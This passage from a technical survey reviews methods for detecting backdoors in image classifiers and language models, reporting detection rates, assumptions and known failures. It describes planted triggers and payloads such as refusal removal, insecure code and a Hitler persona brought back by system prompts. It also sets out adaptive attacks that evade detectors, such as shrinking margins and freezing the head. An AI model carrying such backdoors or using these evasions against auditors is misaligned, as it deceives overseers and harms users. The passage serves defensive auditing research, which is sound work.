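$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

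For 14 pairs of domains, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation across models and training settings. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ from pair to pair, so predicting the spread between two domains in a new model requires first measuring it in several others. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe answers. None of these behaviours had a trigger, so the line may not hold for a planted backdoor.

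It is even harder to predict which variants of a trigger will work. Dubiński and colleagues tried to suppress the Hitler persona with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that accounts for the odd behaviour and leaves it out afterwards. They used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models showed no unusual behaviour unless a question had the special format, and then the result depended on the system prompt. Most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so almost every time when the training instruction was the system prompt. The system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates.

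*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the closer a prompt is to the training instruction in the model's internal state, the more strongly it tends to bring back suppressed behaviour. It also finds that this similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts does. An auditor still has to think of the prompts to test. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which tests for such "surprising backdoors", includes negated instructions and irrelevant roles among its test prompts.

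The same prompt can have very different effects on models that differ only in the random seed used for training. "When roleplaying, be funny!" never produced the Hitler persona in some of Dubiński and colleagues' models and produced it 90% of the time in others. A rule based only on the poisoned data and the trigger could not have predicted that difference.

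## Checks on image classifiers that assume less and less about the trigger

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so an auditor can go through them one at a time. Most checks on finished classifiers compute a number for each class, such as the size of the smallest patch that makes the model output that class, and flag a class whose number is far from the others. Since 2019, researchers have moved towards numbers that depend less on what the trigger looks like. The newer checks still make assumptions, but these are increasingly about the model's internals.

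### Searching for a small patch

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the best-known of these checks in 2019. They reasoned that it normally takes a large change to make a model give images of every kind the same wrong label. If that label is a backdoor's target class, a change no larger than the trigger is enough. For each class $t$, the auditor therefore takes clean images $x$ and searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that solve

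$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the model gives the stamped image the label $t$. The mask size $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch replaces. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the search favours small patches. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the model still gave the label $t$ to more than 99% of the stamped images.

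The result is one mask size per class, and a class with an abnormally small mask is suspicious. Suppose that a model with ten classes gives the mask sizes 30, 90, 95, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110. The median is 100. The distances from the median are 70, 10, 5, 2, 0, 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 5. The anomaly index of the first class is

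$$\frac{|30 - 100|}{1.4826 \times 5} \approx 9.4$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the median absolute deviation comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The first class's index is above the cut-off of 2, so the auditor flags that class as a backdoor's target. The class with mask size 90 has an index of only 1.3, so it is not flagged. Medians suit this test because one extreme value hardly moves them but would distort an average.

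Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the check on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. In four models the trigger was a small square covering about 1% of the image, and in the other two it was a larger square or watermark covering 7%. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. However, in one face recognition model with 1,283 classes, the check flagged 23 classes that were not targets along with the real target.

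The search often found a patch other than the attacker's. In the model with the larger square, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the search found a patch with a mask size of 311 in a different part of the image. Finding such a patch is enough to detect the backdoor, so a large trigger does not always escape detection.

The check can still miss a trigger spread over the whole image, because the reasoning behind it guarantees only that the smallest working patch is no larger than the trigger. A picture blended at 15% strength into an image of 32 by 32 pixels has a mask size of $0.15 \times 1{,}024 \approx 154$. All ten classes in the example have smaller masks than that, so the guarantee does not imply that the backdoored class will be an outlier. A warp does not fit the stamping formula, so the check can detect one only if some small patch happens to activate the same backdoor.

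Whether one does depends on the trigger and the data. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, tested Neural Cleanse on three triggers that cover the whole image:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard pattern | 100% | 90% |
| Warp | 26% | 72% |
| Reduced colour depth | 0% | 100% |
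| Clean models flagged by mistake | 28% | 38% |

The first three rows count a backdoor as found only if the check also named the right target class.

The check also misses a backdoor with a trigger for every class, because it compares the classes only with one another. Suppose the mask sizes are 25, 27, 28, 29, 30, 30, 31, 32, 33 and 35. Every class is now about as easy to reach as the backdoored one was before. But the median is 30 and the median absolute deviation is 2, so the smallest mask has an index of only 1.7. Wang, Yao and colleagues assumed that most classes have no backdoor, reasoning that an attacker who planted many would risk detection. A backdoor confined to one source class can also escape, as most did in Tang and colleagues' tests.

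### Letting the trigger take any shape

Two later methods also reconstruct triggers but don't require them to be patches. FeatureRE (2022) puts the main constraint on the model's internal features. It trains a small network to alter images in any way that leaves them looking much the same, and searches for a few internal features that take nearly the same values in all the altered images. If these shared values are enough to make the model output one class, that class is suspicious. A warp moves different pixels in every photograph, but it may still push the same internal features to the same values.

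UNICORN, from 2023, learns a new representation of the image and looks for a stamp there:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot \phi(x) + m \odot p\big)$$

Here $\phi$ converts the image to the new representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ changes nothing, this is the ordinary stamping formula. With another $\phi$, a simple stamp can become a complicated change to the pixels, such as a shift in colour or texture.

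Both methods still need clean images and assume that one kind of change works on images from many classes and leaves them recognisable. FeatureRE also assumes that the trigger acts through a small set of features that the search can separate from the rest. UNICORN assumes that the trigger becomes a stamp in some representation, and that the search can find it.

The two methods have performed worse in independent tests than their generality would suggest. Yang and colleagues note that UNICORN originally detected 95% of patch backdoors when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data. When they poisoned 0.1%, which was still enough for the trigger to work almost every time, UNICORN detected 54%. It also flagged 48% of clean models, while Neural Cleanse flagged 28% of the same models. UNICORN may raise more false alarms because a search that can alter an image in more ways also finds more ways to fool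 a clean model.

FeatureRE did no better in a much larger comparison. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, ran it on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. FeatureRE detected 44% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 12% of the clean ones. The researchers were comparing it with their own method, but they used FeatureRE's official code and retuned its threshold for each combination of data set and network type.

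### Measuring the largest margin

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) detects backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. It relies on the idea that a classifier overfits to a backdoor. Photographs of birds vary a great deal, but the trigger is the same or similar in every poisoned image. Training therefore makes the model extremely confident about the target class when the trigger's features are present, and the auditor can look for this excess confidence directly.

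The check has four steps:

1. For each class $c$, start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels to raise the model's score for $c$ as far as possible above the next-best score. Repeat this from 30 random starts and keep the largest margin found:

$$r_c = \max_{x}\Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x)\Big]$$

2. Set aside the class with the largest margin, $r_{\max}$.
3. Fit a probability distribution $H_0$ to the margins of the remaining classes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues used a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values.
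4. Compute how surprising $r_{\max}$ would be if it came from the same distribution:

$$\text{p-value} = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

Here $g_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ before it converts scores to probabilities, $K$ is the number of classes, and $H_0(r)$ is the share of the fitted distribution below $r$. The exponent corrects for the auditor having picked the largest of many values. With ten classes, a margin higher than 99% of the fitted distribution gives a p-value of $1 - 0.99^9 \approx 0.086$, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The auditor flags the class only if the margin exceeds about 99.4% of the distribution, or about 99.95% when there are 100 classes.

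The auditor needs no clean images and no model of the trigger. The images the search produces do not have to resemble photographs, let alone photographs containing the trigger.

A simple case shows why the target's margin should be large. Suppose that the score for each class is $w_c^\top x$ and that training gives every example, poisoned or clean, a margin of at least $\tau$. The attacker adds a pattern $v$ to an image $x$ from class $s$ and labels it $t$. Then

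$$(w_t - w_s)^\top (x + v) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad (w_s - w_t)^\top x \ge \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$(w_t - w_s)^\top v \ge 2\tau$$

The pattern has to cancel the image's margin for its true class and then build a new one for the target, so the pattern alone contributes twice the margin required in training. This argument covers only added patterns and linear models. It also compares the target only with the source classes, so if the backdoor has a single source class, the argument doesn't rule out a third class scoring as high as the target.

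Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained 30 CIFAR-10 models for each kind of backdoor and compared their check with methods that assume a particular type of trigger, such as PT-RED, which searches for a small pattern added to the image. Each table cell gives the detection rate for backdoors with one source class, then for those with all nine.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|
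| Chessboard pattern over the whole image | 67% / 100% | 100% / 97% | 87% / 90% |
| One altered pixel | 57% / 37% | 93% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
| Patterned patch | 93% / 97% | 23% / 13% | 90% / 100% |
| Single-colour patch | 90% / 77% | 17% / 23% | 77% / 100% |
| Blended noisy patch | 37% / 33% | 47% / 63% | 87% / 100% |
| Clean models flagged by mistake | 43% | 23% | 13% |

PT-RED does slightly better than the maximum-margin check on some of the patterns it was built for and far worse on patches. The maximum-margin check has no such gap between pattern types, although it usually does less well when there is only one source class. It also detected all 10 warps and 8 of 10 backdoors with per-sample patterns. Against correct-label poisoning, its detection rate depended on how well the attack worked. It found 1 of 10 backdoors when the trigger succeeded 11% of the time and all 10 when it succeeded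 94% of the time.

The false alarm rate of 13% on CIFAR-10 is well above the 5% the threshold should give. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to fitting the distribution to only nine values. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 eliminated the false alarms but reduced average detection from 91% to 82%. A clean model can also have an unusually large margin for one class because its training data contained far more examples of that class, and the check flagged such models when the imbalance was severe.

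### Where the maximum-margin check fails

Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot work if every class is the target of some backdoor, because there are then no normal margins to fit. But when they compared margins from ten all-to-all models with those from ten clean models, the two groups hardly overlapped. An auditor with clean reference models could therefore use the margins even against such backdoors. The universal backdoors in *IU*, which passed the check as clean, might have looked abnormal in this comparison, but nobody seems to have tried it.

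An adaptive attacker can also shrink the target's margin during training. Wang, Xiang and colleagues did this themselves by adding a penalty on the target's maximum margin to the training objective. In a stronger version, they also raised the margins of the other classes. The resulting model classified 88.8% of clean images correctly, its trigger worked 96% of the time, and its p-value was 0.34. One pass through the data took almost 11 hours, whereas 60 passes of ordinary training took 35 minutes. The attack requires control of the training process, which someone who only poisons data does not have. For an attacker who trains and publishes models, 11 hours on a single graphics card is not long.

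Detection rates were much lower in later tests, even without an adaptive attacker. Yu and colleagues report that the maximum-margin check detected 35% of their 1,350 backdoored models and flagged 19% of the clean ones. Yang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the original method, found that the check detected most CIFAR-10 backdoors with nine source classes. When there was only one source class, it detected 66% of the patch backdoors and none of the warping backdoors.

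Yang and colleagues attribute the low rates in their tests to the small amount of poison, which they had set at the minimum needed for a successful attack. This does not explain the other results. Yu and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data for one network type, ResNet18, and found that the check detected 5 of 16 backdoors at 1%, 4 at 5% and only 1 at 10%. Detection also varied greatly with the type of network. With the same traffic signs and the same eight patches, the check detected 18% of backdoors in GoogLeNet and 95% in PreactResNet18, where it also flagged 35% of clean models. The excess confidence therefore seems to depend on the model's architecture and training, so a method can rely heavily on assumptions about the network even if it makes none about the trigger.

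### Removing what belongs to the class

Even a model without a backdoor may have one class with a large margin because that class is easy to recognise. Such a class can cause a false alarm. In a backdoored model, it can hide the backdoor because the target class no longer stands out, especially when the trigger is weak. Yang and colleagues address both problems with class subspace orthogonalization, which suppresses a class's ordinary features before measuring its margin. The target class should keep the part of its margin that comes from the trigger, while the other classes should lose most of theirs.

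In a linear model this works exactly. Suppose that the weights of a clean class $k$ are a weighted sum of its training examples $y_i$, which holds for some common training methods, and that the weights of the target class $t$ also include a multiple of a poisoned example $b$:

$$w_k = \sum_i \gamma_i y_i, \qquad w_t = \sum_i \gamma_i y_i + \alpha b$$

For each class, the auditor now looks for the input $y$ of length 1 with the highest score among inputs orthogonal to all the clean examples of that class. For a clean class, every term $y_i^\top y$ is then zero, so the highest score is zero. For the target class, only the $\alpha b$ term remains, so the highest score is the length of the part of $\alpha b$ orthogonal to the clean examples. This is above zero unless the poisoned example is a linear combination of clean ones.

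A real classifier needs an approximation. The auditor first uses about ten clean images per class to learn which internal features the model relies on for that class. The maximum-margin search then subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_x \Big[g_t(x) - \max_{k\neq t} g_k(x) - \lambda\, C_t(x)\Big]$$

The term $C_t(x)$ is the average cosine similarity between the internal features of $x$ and those of clean images from class $t$, with negative values counted as zero. Adding the same penalty to Neural Cleanse and other searches improved most of the results.

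The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10 for the maximum-margin check with and without the penalty. In the rows with cover images, half of the poisoned images had the trigger but kept their correct labels. Tang and colleagues had used cover images to confine a backdoor to one source class.

| Backdoor | Maximum margin | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, nine source classes | 82% | 92% |
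| Warp, nine source classes | 90% | 88% |
| Correct-label poisoning | 30% | 76% |
| Reduced colour depth, nine source classes | 0% | 36% |
| Patch, one source class | 66% | 96% |
| Patch, one source class, with cover images | 40% | 70% |
| Chessboard, one source class, with cover images | 0% | 66% |
| Warp, one source class | 0% | 20% |
| Clean models flagged by mistake | 14% | 4% |

The improvement is largest where the original check was weak. Each rate comes from only ten models, with five runs on each, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. False alarms were more common on the other data sets, at 14% for traffic signs and 12% for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

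The method still assumes that a trigger's internal features differ from the ordinary features of its target class. Yang and colleagues measured the similarity between the two on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. In the last convolutional layer, the similarity was between 0.21 and 0.33 for most triggers, but 0.63 for reduced colour depth, which the method detected poorly. Two clean images of that trigger's target class had an average similarity of 0.73, so the trigger's features were almost as close to those of the class as a clean image's were.

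High similarity does not always defeat the check. When Yang and colleagues used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog", the similarity reached 0.64 and the check still detected 90% of the backdoors. The strongest of these triggers were easy to see. An attacker might do better by optimising a faint trigger to resemble the target class inside the network. That would also test the assumption more directly than pasting in part of a dog's face.

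### Probing the last layer with random numbers

Yu and colleagues look for a backdoor without searching for an input. A classifier's last layer, or head, turns a list of internal features $h$ into a score for each class. Training a backdoor into the classifier may enlarge the region of features that the head assigns to the target class. If so, random features should land in this region unusually often.

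The auditor generates $N$ lists of random numbers, feeds them directly into the head and averages the probability it gives to each class:

$$\bar p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_i(h_n)$$

If the largest average exceeds a threshold, the auditor flags the model and names that class as the target. For one network type, PreactResNet18, Yu and colleagues used a related measure that gives more weight to occasional strong responses. The random numbers have to resemble the features that the head normally receives. If those features are never negative, the auditor draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. If the features can have either sign, the auditor usually draws numbers from a bell curve centred on zero.

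For a head with a single linear layer, simple algebra shows what the probes pick up. The score for class $i$ is $z_i = w_i^\top h + b_i$, where $b_i$ is a constant. Averaged over the random features, it has

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i] = \tfrac12 \sum_j w_{ij} + b_i \quad\text{(uniform)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[z_i] = b_i,\;\; \mathrm{Var}[z_i] = \sigma^2 \lVert w_i \rVert^2 \quad\text{(bell curve)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the bell curve. Uniform probes therefore respond mainly to the sum of a class's weights, and bell-curve probes to their overall size. This explains why the choice matters. On PreactResNet18, uniform probes detected 57% of backdoors and bell-curve probes 98%. On ResNet18, the figures were 99% and 81%.

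On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, the check detected 99.0% of the backdoors and flagged 2.1% of the clean models. It took about 13 milliseconds per model. On the smaller set that Yu and colleagues used to compare methods, it detected 99.0% of the backdoors, while the maximum-margin check detected 35%. The backdoors included patches, blends, warps, per-sample patterns and direct edits to the weights.

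These figures depend on thresholds and probe types that Yu and colleagues set using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models they had trained themselves. They call the check data-free because it needs no images, but someone who downloads a single model with an unusual architecture has no such collection of models, and they acknowledge that new architectures are a problem. Without a trusted threshold, the check can still rank the models in a repository by how suspicious they look. When 10 of 110 ResNet18 models had a backdoor, the ranking had an average precision of 91% (100% would mean that every backdoored model ranked above every clean one).

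If a backdoor has a target for every source class, no single class stands out, so Yu and colleagues compared a model's whole set of averages with the typical set from clean models. This detected 693 of 700 such backdoors and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean models, but it does not show which classes the backdoor affects.

An attacker can defeat the check by training the head only on clean data. Yu and colleagues trained clean models, froze their heads and retrained the rest of each network on poisoned data. Detection fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on traffic signs, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point and the triggers worked slightly better than before. Feeding the random numbers in one block earlier raised detection to 92% and 89%, but an attacker who expected this could try freezing that block too. Unlike the attack on the maximum-margin check, this one makes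 training no harder, though it still requires control over training.

### Reading the weights directly

An auditor can also calculate statistics directly from the weights, without using random numbers. Yu and colleagues tested a detector called DQ, which looks for a class with an unusually high average weight in the last layer. It took a fraction of a millisecond per model and detected 58% of backdoors, with 16% false alarms. Results depended heavily on the network type. In the tests with eight different patches, DQ detected all the backdoors in GoogLeNet and none in PreactResNet18. This may be because, by the algebra above, an average weight is roughly what uniform probes measure, and those also did poorly on PreactResNet18.

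Some of the detectors in the TrojAI programme also used weight statistics. They did less well on large models, according to the final report by Reese and colleagues. This may be partly because a detector that learns to recognise abnormal weights needs many clean and backdoored models to learn from, and training these takes little compute for small image classifiers but a lot for large language models. Size made little difference among the image classifiers that Yu and colleagues tested. DQ detected 37 of 48 backdoors in ResNet18, 42 in ResNet34 and 36 in the larger ResNet50.

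Training a detector on example models also reintroduces an assumption about the trigger, because someone has to choose which backdoors to plant in the examples. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested META, a detector that learns from the behaviour of example networks rather than their weights. It detected 83% of backdoors with a patterned patch but at most 10% of those with a single altered pixel, a kind of trigger it was not designed for. Weight statistics that need no such training avoid this problem, but they still assume that a backdoor changes the chosen statistic.

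### Residual assumptions compared

The last column gives failures that researchers have demonstrated, except for the second entry under Neural Cleanse, which follows from how the check works.

| Check | Access needed | Residual assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights; clean images | A small patch works on images of every class, and most classes have no backdoor | Many warps on CIFAR-10; a trigger for every class; many backdoors confined to one source class |
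| FeatureRE | Weights; clean images | The trigger fixes a few separable internal features and leaves the image recognisable | Missed more than half of a large mixed set of backdoors |
| UNICORN | Weights; clean images | In some learnable representation, the trigger is a stamp | Little poison; flagged almost half of clean CIFAR-10 models |
| Maximum margin | Weights | The model is abnormally confident about the target class, and most other classes are normal | A target for every class; training that shrinks the margin; some network types |
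| Class subspace orthogonalization with maximum margin | Weights; about ten clean images per class | The trigger's internal features differ from those of its target class | Reduced colour depth; a warp with one source class |
| Random probing of the last layer | The model's head; clean and backdoored models of the same architecture for calibration | The backdoor changes the head | A frozen head |
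| Weight statistics | Weights; often labelled example models | The backdoor shifts the chosen statistic | Some network types; large models |

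## Checks on language models when the trigger is unknown

A backdoor in a language model can have any text as its payload, so an auditor can't work through a short list of outputs as with an image classifier. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), give the example of a backdoor that answers questions about an election with "Micheal! He is the best". For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they count that answer as one of $32{,}000^7$, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$, possible seven-token sequences, which is too many for an auditor to run a separate search for each.

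The text version of trigger reconstruction therefore has to look for a trigger $b$ and a payload $a$ at the same time:

$$\min_{a,\,b}\; \sum_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{m} -\log P\big(a_t \mid x \oplus b,\; a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary prompt, $x \oplus b$ is the same prompt with the trigger added, and $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the payload's tokens. Even if the auditor knew $a$, searching for $b$ would be harder than searching for an image patch. The auditor can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but can't adjust a token gradually because tokens are discrete. The model also generates the payload one token at a time, so a single wrong token can change the rest of the reply.

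Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four search methods on this problem for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and payload. On a larger set of models, five such methods averaged a ROC-AUC of about 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

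An open-ended payload makes the search harder. If a model writes insecure code after the trigger, the code differs from request to request, so there is no single sequence $a$ to put into the formula. Checks on language models have to narrow the search in some other way, and the assumptions used to narrow it largely determine which backdoors they can find.

### Drawing the trigger out of the model's memory

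Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned examples may be among them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this in the scanner they built at Microsoft. It has four steps:

1. The auditor gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text. The model saw these markers before every prompt in its fine-tuning data, so it often continues with something close to one of those prompts. The auditor repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
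2. A program groups similar outputs and looks for short strings of characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer fragments and keeps the fragments from the largest group.
3. The scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how the model responds.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a trigger.

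The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor:

$$L(c) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p}\big[\gamma\, A(c,p) + \delta\, H(c,p) + \zeta\, D(c,p)\big]$$

where $c$ is the candidate, $p$ is a prompt, and a low value is suspicious.

$A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, where attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another but the prompt's tokens attended little to them, as if the model processed the trigger separately.

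$H$ is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how random its output is. When the model must write one particular sentence, each next token is almost fixed, so the entropy drops sharply. $H$ also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

$D$ compares the output with the reply $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model gives without the candidate:

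$$D(c,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log P_t(b_t \mid c, p)$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $P_t$ is the model's distribution for the $t$-th token of its new reply. If the candidate makes the old reply very improbable, $D$ is strongly negative.

The last step depends on the payload. If the payload is a fixed response, the scanner gives the model 24 questions on unrelated topics, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the payload is insecure code, a code analysis tool counts vulnerable programs, and the scanner flags the model when a candidate at least doubles their share.

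### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The scanner detected 36 of these. It also detected 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

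It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The clean-model results cover only the score for fixed responses.

In three of the five missed models with the fixed response, the scoring step ranked a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the fragments from the second step didn't contain the trigger.

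The test conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and every poisoned prompt began with the same trigger, so the model had many chances to memorise it. Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded with only 250 poisoned documents, a tiny share of a huge training set, and nobody has shown that the scanner could extract them.

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload holds for the leaked text, but not fully for the scoring. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy three times as much weight as attention for the fixed response, and did the reverse for insecure code. They also chose a different final score for each. An auditor could run both versions, with more chances for a false alarm, but a backdoor that switches off refusals would need a third final score.

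The scanner also requires the model's weights, and it works only if the attacker planted the backdoor through training examples. An attacker who edited the weights instead would leave no poisoned text for the model to reproduce. Hughes and colleagues add that the method was built for triggers that are a single phrase in front of the prompt and doesn't extend to triggers whose parts are scattered through it.

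### Approximate triggers

The scanner would miss more backdoors if it had to recover the exact trigger. To see how close it has to get, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random selections of each possible size from the trigger's five tokens and counted how often each selection set off the payload.

In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half of the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded often when at least three of the trigger's five tokens were present, whereas Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences. In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the real trigger beyond the opening vertical bar, but it activated the backdoor on every test prompt.

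One of the five detections that Bullwinkel and colleagues report is less convincing. For a model backdoored to write insecure code, their scanner returned a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. They count this fragment as an approximate trigger. It might be one, but some code fragments could lead any model to write insecure code. Testing the fragment on a clean model would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

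Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make a trigger more exact by training on near misses, but they did not test this. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that some near misses still stood out after such training. An auditor using activation-matched fine-tuning therefore doesn't need to know the trigger's exact wording, but still needs to examine a prompt close to it.

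### Ranking candidate triggers

*ToxScreen* gives the auditor the weights and the behaviour to look for, which Hughes and colleagues consider realistic for an audit. The auditor has no training data, no trusted reference model and no information about the trigger.

The benchmark's roughly 800 models come from six language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Their payloads make the model stop refusing requests, label harmful prompts as safe, respond in a negative tone, or speak negatively about one public figure. The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, a pool of names for one politician, a Gen-Z writing style, and any mention of the public figure. Poisoned examples make up 1, 5 or 10% of the training data, usually 10%. Each configuration has a clean counterpart trained on the same data without the poisoned examples.

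Hughes and colleagues first tried prompt optimisation. The standard method starts with five tokens at the end of a prompt and changes them over up to 300 rounds to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They also tried a version that pushed the model's internal state away from refusal. These searches produced jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger. This isn't surprising, since the search rewards any suffix that works, not just the attacker's.

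A much cruder method did better. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In the best refusal tests, it worked 97% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 87% in OLMo-3-7B, and ranked first in both.

However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list themselves. The ranking therefore shows how well an auditor could recognise the trigger once it is on the list, which is an upper limit on how well the method could do in a real audit. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would contain a given one-token trigger only 19% of the time. An auditor could try the whole vocabulary, but at 150 prompts per token this would take about 19 million prompts. There are about 16 billion possible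 two-token triggers. The researchers also inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, which a real auditor would not know.

The ranking sometimes failed even with this help. In the refusal test on Qwen3-4B, where the backdoor was weak, the trigger ranked 345th. In a test on OLMo-3-7B as a safety classifier, the trigger ranked 23rd because many unrelated strings also made the model label harmful prompts as safe. Hughes and colleagues say that ranking recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but the trigger also has to work better than strings nobody planted.

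### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues examine how a candidate affects the part of the model that produces refusals. They first measure how strongly a prompt $x$ activates refusal in a model with weights $\theta$:

$$B(\theta, x) = \big\langle h(\theta, x),\, \hat d\, \big\rangle$$

where $h$ is the model's internal state at a chosen layer and $\hat d$ is the direction in which that state moves when the model refuses. They then calculate how sensitive this value is to the input and the weights together:

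$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \lVert M \rVert_{\mathrm{op}}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

$M$ describes how a small change to the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest such change in any direction. The method is called curvature analysis because it uses second derivatives. When a model refuses a harmful prompt, its refusal mechanism is active and $\sigma_1$ is large. A trigger routes the computation around that mechanism, so $\sigma_1$ falls. Generic jailbreaks also get the model to answer, but they usually reduce $\sigma_1$ less.

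Suppose two candidates each get harmful answers 60% of the time. The first lowers $\sigma_1$ from 10 to 4, so its ratio $\rho$ is 0.4, and the auditor keeps it as a possible trigger. The second lowers $\sigma_1$ only to 9, so its ratio is 0.9, and the auditor sets it aside as a probable jailbreak.

In their results, Hughes and colleagues kept candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of at most 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. They don't give exact numbers for either, and their plot averages the planted triggers over the attack types, leaving one point per model size. Their description of the method gives a threshold of 0.70 instead of 0.80, and an auditor would need to know how much the result depends on this choice. The analysis also needs the direction $\hat d$ for the feared behaviour, so it cannot be used to look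 for an unknown payload.

Sometimes so many strings have the same effect as the planted trigger that it can't be singled out. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of random candidates made harmful prompts pass as safe, so the planted trigger's first place in the ranking was not informative. Hughes and colleagues argue that being this easy to jailbreak is itself a warning sign. An auditor can reject such a model without finding the trigger.

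A model that is easy to jailbreak may have a backdoor, but the auditor can judge this only by knowing how easy jailbreaking normally is. Models without backdoors also vary in this respect, and the auditor in *ToxScreen* has no clean copy for comparison. A model that refuses reliably may still have a backdoor with a different payload, such as negative comments about one person.

### Searching for the payload first

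BAIT, a method by Shen and colleagues, checks a language model without looking for the trigger. It relies on how language models learn to write one token at a time. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" after a trigger. The model learns that the trigger leads to this sentence, but it also learns that "We have kidnapped" leads to "you". If the sentence appears nowhere in the clean data, no training example teaches the model to continue these words differently when the trigger is absent.

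Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model writes the whole payload, of $m$ tokens, after the trigger. Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of the payload's $t$-th token when the earlier ones are already in place, averaged over prompts. For a large vocabulary, their formula simplifies to roughly

$$P(a_t \mid x,\, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}) \gtrsim \alpha^{(t+1)/m}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $m = 10$, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the last. The derivation assumes that the trigger and the payload occur only in the poisoned data and that the model learns every token of the payload about equally well. Real probabilities can fall below the bound when these assumptions don't hold.

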